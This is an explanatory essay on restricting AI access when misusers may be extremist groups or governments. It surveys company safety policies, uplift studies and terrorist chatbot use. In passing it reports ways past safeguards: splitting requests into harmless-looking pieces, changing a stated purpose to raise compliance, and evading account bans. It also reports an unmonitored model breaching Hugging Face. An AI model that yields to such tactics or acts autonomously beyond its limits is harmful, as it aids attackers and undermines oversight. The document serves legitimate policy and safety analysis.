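# Restricting access to AI when the possible misusers include governments as well as extremist groups

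## What is the argument for restricting access to AI, and what does it assume about the misuser?

An access restriction is any measure that limits who can use an artificial intelligence (AI) system or what they can use it for. A company restricts access when it trains a chatbot to refuse certain requests or closes a customer's account. A government restricts access when it blocks the sale of advanced chips to another country. Both usually do so to prevent misuse. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023), a paper by two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, defines misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes". Governments misuse AI, and political campaigns and the companies that build it can too. But people tend to picture the misuser as a terrorist, someone with few resources whom the authorities want to stop, and an argument that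 assumes this kind of misuser may not apply to the others.

Two customers who mean harm might use the same capable language model, which a company offers over the internet. One is a cell of four extremists that wants to make a nerve agent. It has little money, no trained chemist and good reason to hide from the police. The other is an interior ministry that wants to know who is likely to join next month's protests. It commands the police and has a budget, engineers and access to the phone network.

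The ministry has real counterparts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by the company that makes the AI model Claude, describes a consultant, probably based in Bamako, who used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards across the country's three mobile networks. Officers can use it to produce a dossier on any phone number without providing a court order.

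The extremist cell and the government ministry need separate threat models. A threat model describes who might cause a harm, with what means, by what steps, and what would stop them. In its draft guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the US standards agency NIST asks developers to write threat models before they train a model. Each should name the actor, the chain of tasks that leads to the harm, the tasks where the model helps, and the harm itself. NIST adds that a criminal group and a nation state might use the same skill, such as finding software flaws, in ways different enough to need separate threat models. The cell has to carry out physical tasks: buying the precursors, making the agent without being killed by it, and releasing it. The ministry's tasks are mostly software and paperwork, followed by a routine arrest.

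Uplift is the additional harm an actor can do by using an AI system. It depends on the actor as much as on the system. An extremist cell starts with almost nothing and might gain a skill. A government ministry could already do the work with enough staff, so it gains speed and scale. Anthropic describes a Chinese religious-affairs intelligence unit that once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant.

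Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model without the developer. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The gatekeeper is whoever decides who gets access to a restricted system, whether a company, a government agency or both.

### What a gatekeeper can restrict

Gatekeepers have six main tools. Which of them can reach the ministry depends on whether it sits abroad or in the company's own country.

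| Restriction | How it works | Whom it can touch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals and filters | The model declines harmful requests; other software checks prompts and outputs | Anyone who goes through the company's own service |
| Account bans and regional blocks | The company closes accounts or turns away whole countries | The cell, and any foreign agency the company can identify |
| Trusted access | Vetted users get capabilities that the public does not | The cell and most foreign agencies; an agency at home may well pass the vetting |
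| Withheld weights | The company sells use of the model and keeps the weights | Every outsider who wants to run the model unobserved |
| Security against theft | The company guards the weights from intruders and from its own staff | Mainly foreign intelligence services and insiders |
| Export controls | A government blocks sales of chips or chip-making tools | Foreign states and their companies; hardly a cell that needs one account |

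Access restrictions can hinder a misuser without stopping it. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian operator that Anthropic tracked, but the safeguards were less effective when the operator broke the work into harmless-looking pieces and spread them over smaller sessions. In the Malian case, Anthropic banned the consultant's account, which ended the engineering help. The platform kept operating because it runs on the client's own premises with a locally installed model.

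Unlike the other tools, withholding weights cannot be resumed once a gatekeeper gives it up. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that a developer that has released weights cannot revoke the copies and, by default, does not see what people do with them.

NIST's definitions leave a further gap. They distinguish unauthorised access, meaning a break-in, from unauthorised use, in which someone with legitimate access pursues a forbidden purpose. A ministry with a valid contract and its own government's approval may cause harm without doing either. This is authorised misuse, meaning harmful use by someone formally entitled to use or command the system. The six tools are poorly suited to this case because the gatekeeper has already approved the user, and none of them binds the gatekeeper's own leadership.

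### The argument in six premises

The full case for restricting a capability runs as follows.

1. The capability gives some actors large uplift.
2. Some of those actors would use it to cause mass harm.
3. They cannot get the capability elsewhere.
4. The restriction keeps the capability from them.
5. The gatekeeper will not do comparable harm with it.
6. The restriction costs legitimate users less than the harm it prevents.

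If all six premises are true, the gatekeeper should restrict the capability. Most can be partly true. A block that delays an attacker by a year, or stops nine attackers out of ten, still partly satisfies premise 4. Premise 2, on the willingness to do mass harm, is easy to satisfy when millions of people have access, since only a handful need to be willing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the same idea in his "vulnerable world hypothesis", according to which some future technology could leave civilisation open to devastation by default.

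Premise 5, on the gatekeeper's own conduct, is easy to leave out when the feared misuser is a terrorist cell and the gatekeeper is a software company, because hardly anyone wonders whether the company will make nerve agents itself. But when the capability is mass surveillance and the gatekeeper answers to a government, an obvious concern is whether the gatekeeper will misuse it.

### When is it right to restrict the capability itself?

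Anderljung and Hazell give a careful version of the argument that starts by considering where else one could intervene. They describe misuse as a three-stage "Misuse Chain" in which an actor acquires the capabilities, the misuse causes harm, and other people respond. Access restrictions work on the first stage. At the second, a social media platform can slow the spread of a fake image, or an email provider can catch a fraudulent message. The third stage includes punishment, compensation and new rules.

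One of Anderljung and Hazell's cases shows how the stages compare. In 2021 two researchers took MegaSyn, a program for designing drugs, and reversed the scoring that steered it away from toxic molecules. Within a few hours on a 2015 MacBook, it had listed more than 40,000 toxins, some of which it predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Anderljung and Hazell favour acting early, because nobody can do much to limit the harm once such a substance is in the air, and punishment comes too late for the victims. Developers could offer drug-design models only through a hosted service that filters toxic outputs and keeps logs, with an approval process for researchers who work on countermeasures. They think physical chokepoints, such as having chemical-synthesis firms screen their orders, probably matter more. The researchers had built MegaSyn from public data and software, so a determined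 person could build another. Anderljung and Hazell accept this but reply that it is still better for fewer people to have the capability.

By default, though, they prefer to intervene at a later stage, because whoever intervenes then knows more. A request for the best way to break into a certain network may come from a thief or from the network's own security staff, and the model's developer usually cannot tell which. Anderljung and Hazell's shorter essay, *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, gives three conditions that favour restricting the capability anyway: the harm is especially large, measures at the later stages do not suffice, and the restriction can target misuse without affecting much other use. They do not require all three.

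The longer paper turns this into arithmetic. Their test multiplies two ratios:

value ratio × targetedness ratio

The value ratio is the total harm from misuses divided by the total value of legitimate uses. The targetedness ratio is the share of that harm the restriction removes divided by the share of that value it removes. (One sentence in the paper inverts this second ratio, but the equation is correct.) Multiplying the two ratios gives the harm prevented divided by the value lost, so a result above 1 favours the restriction.

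Suppose, using invented figures, that one request in 10,000 is a misuse and that each misuse does 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary request does good. The value ratio is then about 0.1. A filter that blocks 90% of misuses and 3% of ordinary requests has a targetedness ratio of 30. The product of the two ratios is 3, so the filter is worth having. Now add displacement, which happens when a blocked user moves to another model or supplier. If nine in ten of the blocked misusers do that, the filter removes 9% of the harm instead of 90%. The product falls to 0.3, and the filter does more harm than good, unless honest users switch just as easily. Premises 3 and 4, on other sources and on whether the block holds, can therefore determine whether a restriction is worthwhile, even if the capability is as dangerous as anyone fears.

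Anderljung and Hazell count governments among the possible misusers. Their list of misuses includes repressive surveillance by authoritarian states, such as the persecution of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang. They also use the Misuse Chain to explain the US chip controls of October 2022. On their account, the US government restricted hardware because it probably could not interfere with Chinese surveillance at a later stage. They write of what the US government "considers" misuse, and they keep to cases that most people would find harmful because they see misuse as a "contentious and political concept".

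Neither the three conditions nor the formula accounts for the harm that a gatekeeper might do with a capability once others lack it. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) weigh that harm in *Position Paper*, arguing that loose access policies can spread dangerous models with no way to retract them, while overly strict ones can centralise decisions and benefits and may enable abuse of regulatory power.

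### Uplift compared with what?

A chatbot that explains how a toxin works gives no extra help to someone who could have found the same information with a search engine. Kapoor and colleagues built a framework on this observation in February 2024, when governments were deciding what to do about open-weight models. The framework is for assessing marginal risk, the extra risk a model brings beyond web search, other existing technology or closed models. The analyst first identifies the threat, including who the attacker is and what resources they have, and then describes the risk that exists without the model and the defences already in place. After that, the analyst looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily defenders could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published misuse studies against these steps and found six incomplete.

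They rated the marginal risk of open models as low for automated discovery of software flaws and considerable for fake sexual images of real people. But the low rating dates from early 2024. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that individual operators, with Claude's help, had kept up hacking campaigns that would have taken many skilled people a year earlier.

Researchers can measure uplift directly with what Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call an uplift study, which compares how people perform a task with the AI system and with a baseline such as ordinary internet access. For the baseline, a developer can choose either a world without modern AI or the most dangerous model already available. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* documents that companies' safety policies are inconsistent about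 which they mean. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found at least six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose policies refer to competitors' models as a baseline. This baseline appeals to companies because restricting a model adds little safety if a rival gives away a similar one, and in November 2025 the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. But if every developer reasons this way, each new model adds only a little risk to the one before while the total risk keeps rising. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect.

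Comparing a model with a world without AI helps test premise 1, whether the capability gives large uplift, while comparing it with rival models helps test premise 3, whether the misuser could get the capability elsewhere. A model can be very dangerous compared with having no AI and still add nothing to what rival models offer. Developers would then have a weak reason to restrict that one model but a strong reason to agree on limits together. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026), most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools and proprietary models.

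An interior ministry's alternative to a chatbot is more analysts or a contractor, so a search engine is the wrong comparison. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a commercial platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. It traced the work to what appears to be an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor and thought the likely customers were in the Gulf. A study in which novices attempt a laboratory task with and without a chatbot would not measure how much AI helps with this kind of work.

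### Where each misuser strains the argument

For extremist groups, the argument depends mainly on premise 1, large uplift. Nobody disputes the intentions of a cell that means to kill thousands of people, and few would rather see it armed than see a company hold the capability. It is less clear that a lack of knowledge is what holds such groups back. NIST notes that harm to the public often also requires physical infrastructure and a means of distribution, and that existing controls on materials may affect the real risk more than the model does. On the other hand, a group with no expertise has the most to learn from a model.

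When the possible misuser is a foreign state, premises 3 and 4 are more open to doubt, that the actor cannot get the capability elsewhere and that the restriction keeps it away. A state can download an open-weight model, hire a vendor, train its own model or try to steal one. A speaker in the talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* said there was "some debate" about whether a company could prevent such a theft, and about how long it could hold out against a state that was trying.

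Premise 5, that the gatekeeper will not do comparable harm, is harder to defend when the possible misuser is the home government or the AI company itself. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris has argued that the word "misuse" covers two different problems, and the difference matters most in these cases. Every tool in the table depends on an insider who can be trusted to refuse access. A government may make that decision itself or be able to overrule it, and a company that withholds its weights from everyone else still runs the model.

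## Which misusers do AI companies' safety policies plan for?

The largest AI companies publish safety policies that list the dangerous capabilities they test for and the precautions they will take when a model has one. Each company wrote its own policy and can change it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares the policies and lists nine elements they tend to share, including capability thresholds and conditions for halting development. A capability threshold describes something a model might be able to do, such as help make a nerve agent. Companies often specify whom the model would be helping, which shows which misusers they are planning for.

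### Anthropic's thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, has a table of four thresholds. For each one, Anthropic lists what it plans to do regardless of its competitors and what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" when discussing the recommendations, because if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. So if a misuser appears only in the recommendations, Anthropic thinks developers should guard against that misuser but does not promise to do so alone.

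A model reaches the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage, and use it. This covers the extremist cell, at least if one of its members has a science degree. Anthropic's promises are firmest for this threshold. It promises to maintain or improve its "ASL-3" protections, which include classifiers (programs that screen prompts and answers), exemptions for trusted users, and rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards).

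For novel weapons, Anthropic's policy plans for a "well-resourced team", such as a program with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from top international programs. A model reaches the novel-weapons threshold if the team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds, to design and release an agent about as harmful as COVID-19 or worse. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, not the models rivals now sell. Anthropic promises to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model and to tell policymakers about the most worrying routes to a weapon. It recommends stricter protection for the industry, with security strong enough that even well-staffed attackers are unlikely to steal the weights. Anthropic equates this roughly with the fourth of the research organisation RAND's five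 security levels.

Another threshold covers sabotage by AI systems themselves, with no human misuser. The most powerful human misusers come under the threshold for automated research, which a model reaches if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic will also treat this threshold as met if it sees or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. Once the threshold is met, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that neither users, even those backed by a "top-tier" state, nor malicious insiders with the highest level of access will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this will probably require an internal usage policy and controls on everyone who might evade it, "up to and including the company's CEO".

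Under its own plan, Anthropic will pay for ambitious research on security against the world's best-resourced attackers, keep logs of all critical AI development, and have AI search the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders. Anthropic does not promise to keep out a top-tier state or to put controls on its chief executive. The chief executive and one other officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. But at least 200 employees see the unredacted risk reports, and staff can report violations anonymously. An outside reviewer must also examine a report that covers a model past the automated-research threshold if the public version leaves out important information. These checks make it harder for a chief executive to misuse a model in secret, but they would not prevent it.

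States also appear in one of the safety goals that Anthropic sets itself outside the policy. According to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company wanted to get better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its rewards program combined, and hoped this would help it stay ahead of "even state-sponsored threat actors with large teams" trying to get past its safeguards. Anthropic completed the goal in October 2026, but the goal covered only the chemical and biological weapons classifiers, so it does little about a state that wants help with surveillance.

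### What happened to the threshold for state programs

In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold to its safety policy for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (Anthropic 2026, list of past versions). It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 has no threshold for state programs.

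The closest thing to it now is the threshold for a well-resourced team. Anthropic defines the team by its money and staff, so a small state program could qualify. But the new threshold covers only chemical and biological weapons, and it depends on whether a model can replace scarce specialists. A state that already employs such specialists might still work much faster with AI. In May 2026 Anthropic changed the wording again. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a model now has to "functionally substitute" for expertise, whereas before it only had to "significantly help". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 assessment, Zvi Mowshowitz worries that Anthropic will now look only at this route to a weapon.

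Anthropic also narrowed the range of attackers that its security has to stop. In May 2025 it changed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect against any sophisticated insiders or any insiders compromised by a state. Until then the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the danger from known weapons comes from many people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. That argument is reasonable for novices but weaker for a foreign state, which needs only one copy of the weights. Mowshowitz objects that in August 2026 Anthropic was still using ASL-3 security, which did not cover state attackers, while it held an internal model more capable than any it had released.

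### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has three main subjects: sabotage by AI systems, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Misuse by a lawful government customer is not one of them. Mowshowitz finds it odd that Anthropic left out cyberattacks.

The report discusses governments, but in other roles. Anthropic considers whether an AI system might undermine decisions inside major governments, which would make those governments victims. It also describes an authoritarian regime that gains a lasting lead in AI and uses it to wage war and watch its citizens. Anthropic's February 2026 report assessed Claude Gov, the version of Claude for US national security agencies, but that was an alignment assessment, which tests whether the model itself misbehaves and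 has little to do with how an agency uses it.

Anthropic probably also has states in mind when it considers novel weapons, since it says that trying to design them violates international agreements. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic puts the chance that any one actor makes a well-resourced attempt at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that somebody then uses the weapon at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying the highest figures gives 1 in 500 per decade for one actor. Anthropic's high-end total is 1 in 50, which implies about ten such actors. Mowshowitz thinks the figures are too low if those actors include large nations that expect to succeed.

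The report also shows how a misuser might benefit from being classed as an insider. For nearly a year, until April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not run on some of its contractors' conversations because the traffic was labeled "internal use". About 50,000 people had 133 million exchanges without these classifiers running. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's main worry is that there may be other mistakes of the same kind.

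### OpenAI's framework and the missing persuasion category

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Its weapons thresholds resemble those in Anthropic's policy. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives meaningful help to novices who want to make a known weapon, and it can reach the "Critical" level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

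In cybersecurity, OpenAI does not describe the attacker. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from only a general goal. The attacker could be a criminal, a foreign intelligence service or the government at home. Leaving the attacker undescribed means OpenAI cannot overlook an actor, but it gives no guidance on which customers should have the capability.

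The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, also covered persuasion. A model reached the Critical threshold if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. A government propaganda office or a political campaign would be an obvious user of such a model. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company would instead rely on its terms of service and on monitoring for misuse after release. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a risk must now be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and the harm must be immediate or irreversible. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit these criteria. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz accepts that society has to deal with much of the problem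 but does not think this excuses OpenAI from doing its part.

OpenAI has since addressed harmful manipulation again in another document, the Frontier Governance Framework (2026), which explains how the company complies with new laws in California and the European Union. But OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the announcement on August 18. One of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and another model, Astra, was possibly at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI was still using the April 2025 version of the framework when it confirmed that rating in *Path to Astra* on September 1. The changes it announced in August mostly address what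 models do on their own. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes new monitoring that adds about 20% to computing costs and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face.

### Google DeepMind's framework

The weapons threshold in the third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, covers help to actors with low to medium resources, so a wealthy state's weapons program falls outside it. The framework also recommends stronger security against theft of model weights for more dangerous capabilities.

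In the same version, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. It applies to models that could cause severe harm by systematically and substantially changing people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Google DeepMind does not specify who the manipulator would be, so the threshold could apply to a foreign influence operation or to a governing party before an election. The two companies' opposite decisions suggest that persuasion is not simply impossible to measure.

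### Surveillance and politics in the usage policies

Companies deal with surveillance and political manipulation mostly in their usage policies, the rules customers agree to. Anthropic's September 2025 policy bans various kinds of tracking, profiling and censorship. It allows ordinary political discussion but bans deceiving voters and using Claude to target them in campaigns. OpenAI's October 2025 policy is stricter and bans political campaigning and lobbying altogether.

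These rules would have covered the Malian consultant's client if it had been an ordinary customer, but a company's home government may get different rules. Anthropic's usage policy lets it agree special terms with certain government customers, fitted to their "public mission and legal authorities", if it judges that the terms and safeguards are adequate to limit the harm. OpenAI's policy similarly bans national security and intelligence uses unless OpenAI has reviewed and approved them.

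There are good reasons for such a clause. An agency that tracks foreign spies needs to do things that a company should not let a stalker do. But the clause makes the limits on use depend partly on the customer's legal powers, which a government can often widen for itself. The public may also never see the special terms. Protection against government misuse therefore depends heavily on what the company is willing to refuse, which Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed in 2026.

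### Why the companies leave some misusers out

One likely reason is that some misuse is easier to measure. A company can test whether a model helps a novice plan the steps to a weapon. It has no comparable test for whether an interior ministry will abuse a tool that sorts phone records, because the same tool might help find a kidnapper. Anthropic gives ease of assessment as one reason for a different choice, which is to test for automation of AI research before automation in other fields.

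The companies also say that other policies cover the remaining risks. Anthropic keeps its scaling policy for catastrophes, which it describes as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and leaves other harms to its usage policy and its research on social effects. This division is sensible, but the policies work differently. When a model crosses a threshold in a safety policy, the company has to show that its safeguards are good enough and may delay the release, whereas it can close the account of a customer who breaks a usage policy, usually after some of the harm has happened.

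Legality probably matters too, although the companies do not give it as a reason. To plan for lawful misuse by its own government, a company would have to decide in advance which of the government's lawful acts it considers abuses. That is awkward for any company, especially one that wants government contracts.

Rarity does not explain these gaps. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* covers seven kinds of misuse that the company disrupted, including surveillance, influence operations and hacking, but only biological misuse has its own threshold in the scaling policy. Anthropic could reply that most of these cases were far from catastrophic. That is a fair reply about a single surveillance contract, but it is less convincing about a leader who uses AI to take or keep power in a large country, which could well destabilise global systems. Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic's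 planned measures for automated research for not addressing concentration of power. The recommended controls on a chief executive would address part of that problem but do nothing about a government whose use of the model the company has approved.

The table compares the policies. "Partly" means that a rule applies to the actor only in some cases, or that the company recommends protection without promising it.

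| Possible misuser | Anthropic's scaling policy | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Google DeepMind's framework | Usage policies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novices and small extremist groups | Named | Named | Named | Covered by bans on weapons work |
| Well-funded weapons team | Named | Partly: experts making new weapons | Partly: up to medium resources | Covered by bans on weapons work |
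| Foreign state | Partly: named in recommendations on automated research | Partly: cyber thresholds fit any attacker | Partly: security against theft | Partly: bans on surveillance and influence operations |
| Company's own leadership | Partly: controls recommended | Absent | Absent | Absent: the rules are for customers |
| Home government as lawful customer | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly: special terms or approval |
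| Political campaign | Absent | Absent since April 2025 | Partly: manipulation by anyone | Named |

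## How strong is the case for keeping capable AI from terrorist and extremist groups?

Novices and small extremist groups are the only misusers that all three companies' safety policies name, and the case for restricting access is strongest for them. A cell that wants to kill thousands usually lacks the skill to do it, and it cannot advertise for a chemist, sign a contract with an intelligence vendor or train its own model. Prison does not deter people who expect to die in the attack, and an army has little to retaliate against when a group holds no territory. A single successful attack could also account for nearly all the harm from such groups.

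That reasoning applies to weapons that could kill on a huge scale, which few extremists try to build. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief by the terrorism scholar Daniel Byman and the computer scientist V. S. Subrahmanian, reports that guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade. Until recently, extremist groups mainly used AI for propaganda. An AI model's refusal to help may matter a great deal to someone trying to grow a pathogen, but it may make no difference to someone who plans to drive their own car into a crowd.

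### What Aum Shinrikyo had and what it lacked

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known group to have sought both biological and chemical weapons. It had plenty of money, its own laboratories and, as CSIS notes, numerous scientists and engineers. In the early 1990s its members tried several times to release biological agents in and around Tokyo but caused no known deaths. In one 1993 attempt, they sprayed bacteria from a rooftop in the city, but the strain was harmless.

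Aum's chemists had more success, and the cult killed eight people with the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994. In March 1995 it released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. The subway attack killed far fewer people than it might have because the sarin was impure and the method of release was crude.

Aum Shinrikyo had enough money and intent. Masami Tsuchiya, who made its sarin, had trained in organic chemistry. But Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological work, had been a graduate student in virology and was mostly trying to grow bacteria. Aum also worked in secret under a leader whom members did not readily contradict, so Endo could hardly ask an outside specialist why a release had failed.

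A current AI model would probably have helped Endo most with knowledge. He could have described a failed experiment and asked what to check, and the model would not have reported him to the police, though the company running it might have. The model would have helped less with hands-on skill, which people mostly learn by practice, and would have done little to help the cult organise the work. Aum's chemical programme needed a factory, which a chatbot could not have hidden, and the police were preparing to search the cult's buildings when it attacked the subway.

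In the terms of Anthropic's policy, though, Aum was closer to the "well-resourced team" than to the person with an undergraduate science degree. Its failures suggest that AI might add the most danger when a group has some trained people but lacks one particular kind of expertise.

### Can a chatbot teach a novice to work in a laboratory?

The Virology Capabilities Test comes close to measuring the kind of help Endo needed. Experts wrote its questions about practical problems in virology laboratories and chose ones that are hard to answer with a web search. In 2025 expert virologists got about 22% of the questions in their own specialities right, while OpenAI's o3 model got about 44%. A later OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, scored 52% before its release, higher than any of the experts.

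A high score shows that a model can answer a specialist's question, but a terrorist cell also has to ask the right question, recognise a bad answer and do the work by hand. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps people do all of that. Most earlier studies had only asked people to plan experiments on paper, and the few laboratory studies had ten or fewer participants or covered only short tasks.

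Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, working on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Neither group received any training beyond safety and some general tips on using AI.

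Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far from statistically significant, and two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Other results point to a small benefit. In the AI group, 69% of people kept cells growing, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range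 runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI makes success less likely, to 2.62.

The participants' experience helps explain why the benefit was not larger. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often made mistakes in analysing DNA sequences, and novices have trouble noticing such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

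Unlike these participants, an extremist cell would have to set up a laboratory, buy the materials without attracting attention and combine the separate tasks into one project. But the participants had only 156 hours each, and a determined group could spend years.

The trial is therefore good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists in two months. It is much weaker evidence about the far more capable models of late 2026, or about people with some training. Hong and colleagues think experts may gain more from AI than novices do, because experts can judge its answers and ask better follow-up questions. The trial included no one like Endo, but if experts do gain more, someone like him is a greater worry than the beginner whom companies usually describe in their thresholds.

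### How one armed group used AI

Some evidence about conventional attacks comes from people who took part in them. *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) draws on interviews Juelich held in the summer of 2025 and early 2026 with former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, she conducted 57 interviews with 27 people as part of her work at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. They came from both main factions, one of which is Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP).

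The interviewees said the factions used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek before, during and after attacks. The factions used these chatbots to plan raids, identify captured military equipment, repair weapons and make explosives more powerful. One former fighter said his group had once sent 200 men into an attack and lost 60. With the help of AI, the group learned that sending only 20 sometimes made more sense.

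Both factions had set up specialist AI units that managed the accounts and paid for subscriptions. Foreign jihadists, some with links to Islamic State, came to train selected commanders between 2023 and 2025, and about 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one session. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools themselves and passed their questions to a commander or the unit.

AI advice did not always work. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that ISWAP used AI to copy a motorcycle stunt from a film so that its fighters could jump over trenches. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump.

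Juelich does not claim that any attack would have been impossible without AI, and she did not measure how much AI improved the factions' abilities. The 27 former members of an armed group may also remember its successes selectively, or credit AI with things that commanders learned from experience. But their accounts are detailed and contradict the common view that jihadist groups are slow to use AI for anything except propaganda.

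The models sometimes refused, and companies sometimes blocked accounts, but HSToday reports that former members saw these as manageable obstacles. Refusals probably work better against a lone teenager than against an organisation with trained staff, foreign advisers and spare accounts. Juelich did not test whether the latest safeguards would work.

The evidence from richer countries mostly concerns individuals. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* counts at least eleven extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) that lone attackers once relied on "virtual planners", group members who coached them from a conflict zone, and that some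 now ask a chatbot instead. He expects AI to play some part in a lot more attacks, but not to cause many more of them or make them more successful.

It is hard to say what the chatbot adds in such cases. According to a reported Indian charge sheet that CSIS cites, the main suspect in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi learned about explosives from both ChatGPT and YouTube, so he would still have had YouTube if he had been denied access to ChatGPT.

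### What chatbots will tell a would-be attacker

*AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), by the London-based nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism, gives the first results of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, which measures how often AI models help people who ask about terrorism. The nonprofit's researchers put almost 2,500 prompts to 27 models. About a third of the answers gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. The models refused outright in 57% of cases. In another 15%, they opened with a refusal and then supplied the content.

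*Guardrails Under Test*, a longer account of the pilot from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, explains how the researchers tested the objection that this information is already on the internet. They used software to run equivalent web searches, gathered what a competent person could find in a similar time, and graded the difference between those results and the models' answers. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond this baseline. Nine gave accurate instructions that someone could act on.

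The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons or getting firearms. When the researchers changed only the user's stated purpose and kept the technical content the same, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. Developers usually can't verify the purpose a user gives.

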